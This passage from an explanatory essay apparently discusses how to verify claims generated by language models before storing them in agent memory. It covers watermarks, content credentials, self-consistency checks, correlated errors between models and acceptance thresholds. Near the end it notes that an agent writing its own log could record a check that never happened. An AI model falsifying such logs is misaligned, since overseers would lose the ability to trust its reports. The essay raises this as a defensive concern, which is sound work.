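Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its Grok model, in October 2025. In January 2026 *The Verge* published figures from Ahrefs, a company that analyses search data, on ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts. More than 263,000 answers, or about 2%, cited Grokipedia, compared with 2.9 million that cited English Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Grok are different models, so ChatGPT isn't citing its own output in these cases. But a system that finds its claim in Grokipedia should give the page only as much weight as another language model's answer, unless the page leads to an earlier source.

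Search programs can make machine-written pages more prominent. Sunhao Dai and colleagues showed in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024) that neural search programs tend to rank a machine's paraphrase of a passage above the human original. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) traces this bias to the higher scores these programs give to text with predictable wording. In one experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), machine-written pages made up 67% of the available pages but more than 80% of the search results. A machine-written page was therefore about twice as likely to appear as a human one. The accuracy of the answers stayed stable, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the imbalance.

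Commercial search engines may do better, because they also use signals such as links and a site's reputation. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that machines wrote about half of new English-language web articles, but that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. Both estimates depend on a program that detects machine-written text imperfectly.

A publication date can rule out some cases of circular confirmation. If a page was archived before the model existed, its claim can't have come from the model, although the model may have learned the claim from the page. For later pages, the system has to trace the citations back to a source that didn't come from a language model, such as the register or the plate.

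### Watermarks and content credentials

Developers can also mark the text their models generate. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key labels part of the vocabulary "green" before each word, and the model favours green words when several words would fit. A detector with the key counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who doesn't know the key will write about 100 green words in a 200-word text. The probability of 140 or more by chance is below one in ten million.

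Short claims are much harder to mark. "The second bridge opened in 1934" has about eight words and word fragments. All eight would be green by chance in one out of 256 human-written sentences of this length, so a store with a million such sentences would produce about 3,900 false alarms. A model also has few word choices in a factual sentence, because replacing 1934 with a green year would change the claim.

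Rewriting also removes a watermark, and agents' memory programs routinely rewrite text. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since many models don't add one. A detected watermark identifies the program that wrote the text but doesn't show whether the text is true. The correct inference that the first bridge turned fifty in 1981 could have the same watermark as a guess.

Content credentials are signed records of how a file was made and edited. A camera or program attaches them to the file under the C2PA standard, which a group of technology and media companies developed. A valid signature shows who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. It could show that the photograph of the builder's plate came from a particular camera, but not that the plate was right.

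The record also has to survive copying. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. If someone retypes a sentence from a signed document, the copy has no credentials. Both methods can help a system recognise some machine-made material, but the system still can't assume that unmarked material is independent of a model.

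### Asking the same model again

Many developers check a claim by prompting the model about it several times. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies this method to agent memory. Before saving a claim, the program gives the model the claim and its source text and prompts it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports the claim. The program repeats this prompt to get five ratings and saves the claim if their average is at least 0.7.

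A test of the gate used equal numbers of true and false claims. On short, clear texts written for the test, the gate reduced false claims from 50% of the memory to 1.2% and kept essentially every true claim. Separating true claims from false ones was much harder in long conversations.

| Model | LoCoMo: false share of saved claims | LoCoMo: true claims saved | MSC: false share of saved claims | MSC: true claims saved |
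|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 58% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B | 18.9% | 60% | 26.9% | 93% |
| Llama4-Scout | 29.7% | 52% | 40.0% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 68% | 32.1% | 93% |

Because half of the candidates were false, the likelihood ratio of passing equals the number of true claims saved for each false one. For Qwen, this ratio was about 82 on the short texts but 1.9 on the LoCoMo conversations. These conversations often imply a fact without stating it or spread it over many turns, and the gate requires explicit support, so it rejected 42% of the true claims. The samples were small, with 50 pairs of true and false claims from LoCoMo and 41 from MSC.

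The conversation tests were also easier than real use because Zhang and Li put the true version of each fact into memory beforehand, and the gate looked there for support. If the memory had contained a false version, the gate might have accepted that instead. A model also generated the false claims on request by changing one detail of a true claim, so they weren't necessarily mistakes that the checking model would make itself.

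Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, each of which is true, a random error, or a stable misconception, such as a common myth it learned in training. When asked again, the model supports true claims 90% of the time, random errors 30%, and stable misconceptions 95%. The program asks about each claim five times and accepts it if at least four answers support it.

| Kind of claim | Number | Chance of passing | Accepted |
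|---|---|---|---|
| True | 900 | 91.9% | 827 |
| Random slip | 50 | 3.1% | 2 |
| Stable misconception | 50 | 97.7% | 49 |

The share of false claims falls from 10% to about 5.7%, and nearly all the false claims that remain are misconceptions. The check works well against slips because their causes change from one answer to the next. A misconception is in the model's weights and affects every answer, so it is slightly more likely than a true claim to pass the check.

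Asking more questions helps little. A single question would have cut the false share to 7.2%. With an unlimited number of questions and the same 80% requirement, the program would accept every true claim and every misconception, and the false share would be 5.3%. Requiring all five answers to agree would raise the false share to 6.8%, because it would reject 369 true claims and only 11 misconceptions. In tests by Zhang and Li, going from one question to ten improved precision by at most one or two percentage points.

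ConsistencyGate shows the model a source, which can correct a misconception if the source contradicts it and the model follows the source. Zhang and Li recommend the gate for claims taken from documents and tool outputs. They also warn that users may mistake a consistency check for factual verification.

### Asking other models

A second model can catch the first one's misconceptions only if it doesn't share them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for shared errors. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

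*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities increase, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Likely causes are shared training text and training on other models' output. Some of the measured overlap could come from mistakes in the benchmarks, since two good models will agree on the right answer when the answer key is wrong. Benchmark mistakes probably account for a larger share of the best models' apparent errors.

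Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors overlap. Suppose each model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and random, the second would repeat a given wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. Agreement would then be 27 times as likely when the first model is right as when it is wrong. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The probability of repeating a wrong answer rises to 0.3, and the ratio falls to about 3.1. Agreement then raises a credence of 0.9 to 0.966, rather than the 0.996 that independent errors would justify.

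Asking several models has the same limit as asking one model repeatedly. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) compared single answers with several ways of polling models on five benchmarks. Even with 25 times as much computation, polling did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often amplified the models' shared misconceptions.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models give different opening years for a bridge, at least one is wrong, and the claim needs further checking. A developer can make the second model's answer more independent by giving that model evidence the first didn't have, such as the register page or the photograph of the plate. Most of the new information then comes from the evidence, and the second model only has to read it correctly.

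### Where to set the threshold

No check gives certainty about the world, so a system needs a rule for how high a credence is enough. Let F be the cost of accepting a false claim and R the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting a claim with credence p costs (1 − p)F on average, and rejecting it costs pR. Accepting is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + R)

Suppose a wrong opening year does 20 times as much harm as a missing one, because it puts a bridge on the wrong inspection schedule. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 0.952. The first bridge's year meets it, at 0.98. A claim that passed the four-out-of-five check in the example falls short, at 0.943, but would be accepted if a wrong year did only ten times as much harm.

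A claim just below the threshold may justify a better check. At a probability of 0.943, the expected loss is 0.943R from rejecting the claim and about 1.15R from accepting it. A check that almost never failed would therefore be worthwhile if it used resources worth less than about 0.94R. For an opening year, that check might be sending someone to read the plate.

A false claim does more harm when more conclusions depend on it. OpenAI's sign error, for example, invalidated two further manuscripts. Claims that many others will build on therefore need a higher threshold for acceptance. Rejecting a claim often does little harm, because the system can keep it in a provisional store at its current credence and still use it as a lead.

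Promotion shouldn't erase the claim's history. If the photograph of the plate confirms the guess about the second bridge, its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The second bridge opened in 1934 |
| Origin | The system's guess from the look of the steelwork |
| Credence before the check | 0.15 |
| Observation | A separate program read "1934" on the builder's plate, without seeing the guess |
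| Likelihood ratio | 200 |
| Credence after the check | 0.97 |
| Other checks | Two websites, neither of which listed a year |
| Used by | The date of the ninety-year inspection |

The claim remains a generated one that has passed a check, and the model's later restatements of it add nothing to the 0.97.

Wang and colleagues' distinction between support and influence also applies to this record. They use a "candidate" link when information could have flowed from an item into a claim but nobody has established that the item supports the claim. They also propose recording how each log entry was produced and how well it is protected against later changes. This matters if the agent writes its own log, because a model that can invent a year can also log a check that never happened. They found few systems that report any protection against tampering.

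OpenAI's mathematics repository follows part of this practice. According to Free Press Journal, it publishes corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. Each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap in its proof.

The bridge's record would allow a similar correction. If an engineer found that the plate came from an older bridge on the same site, the system could remove the ratio of 200, return the credence to 0.15 and reopen the inspection date.
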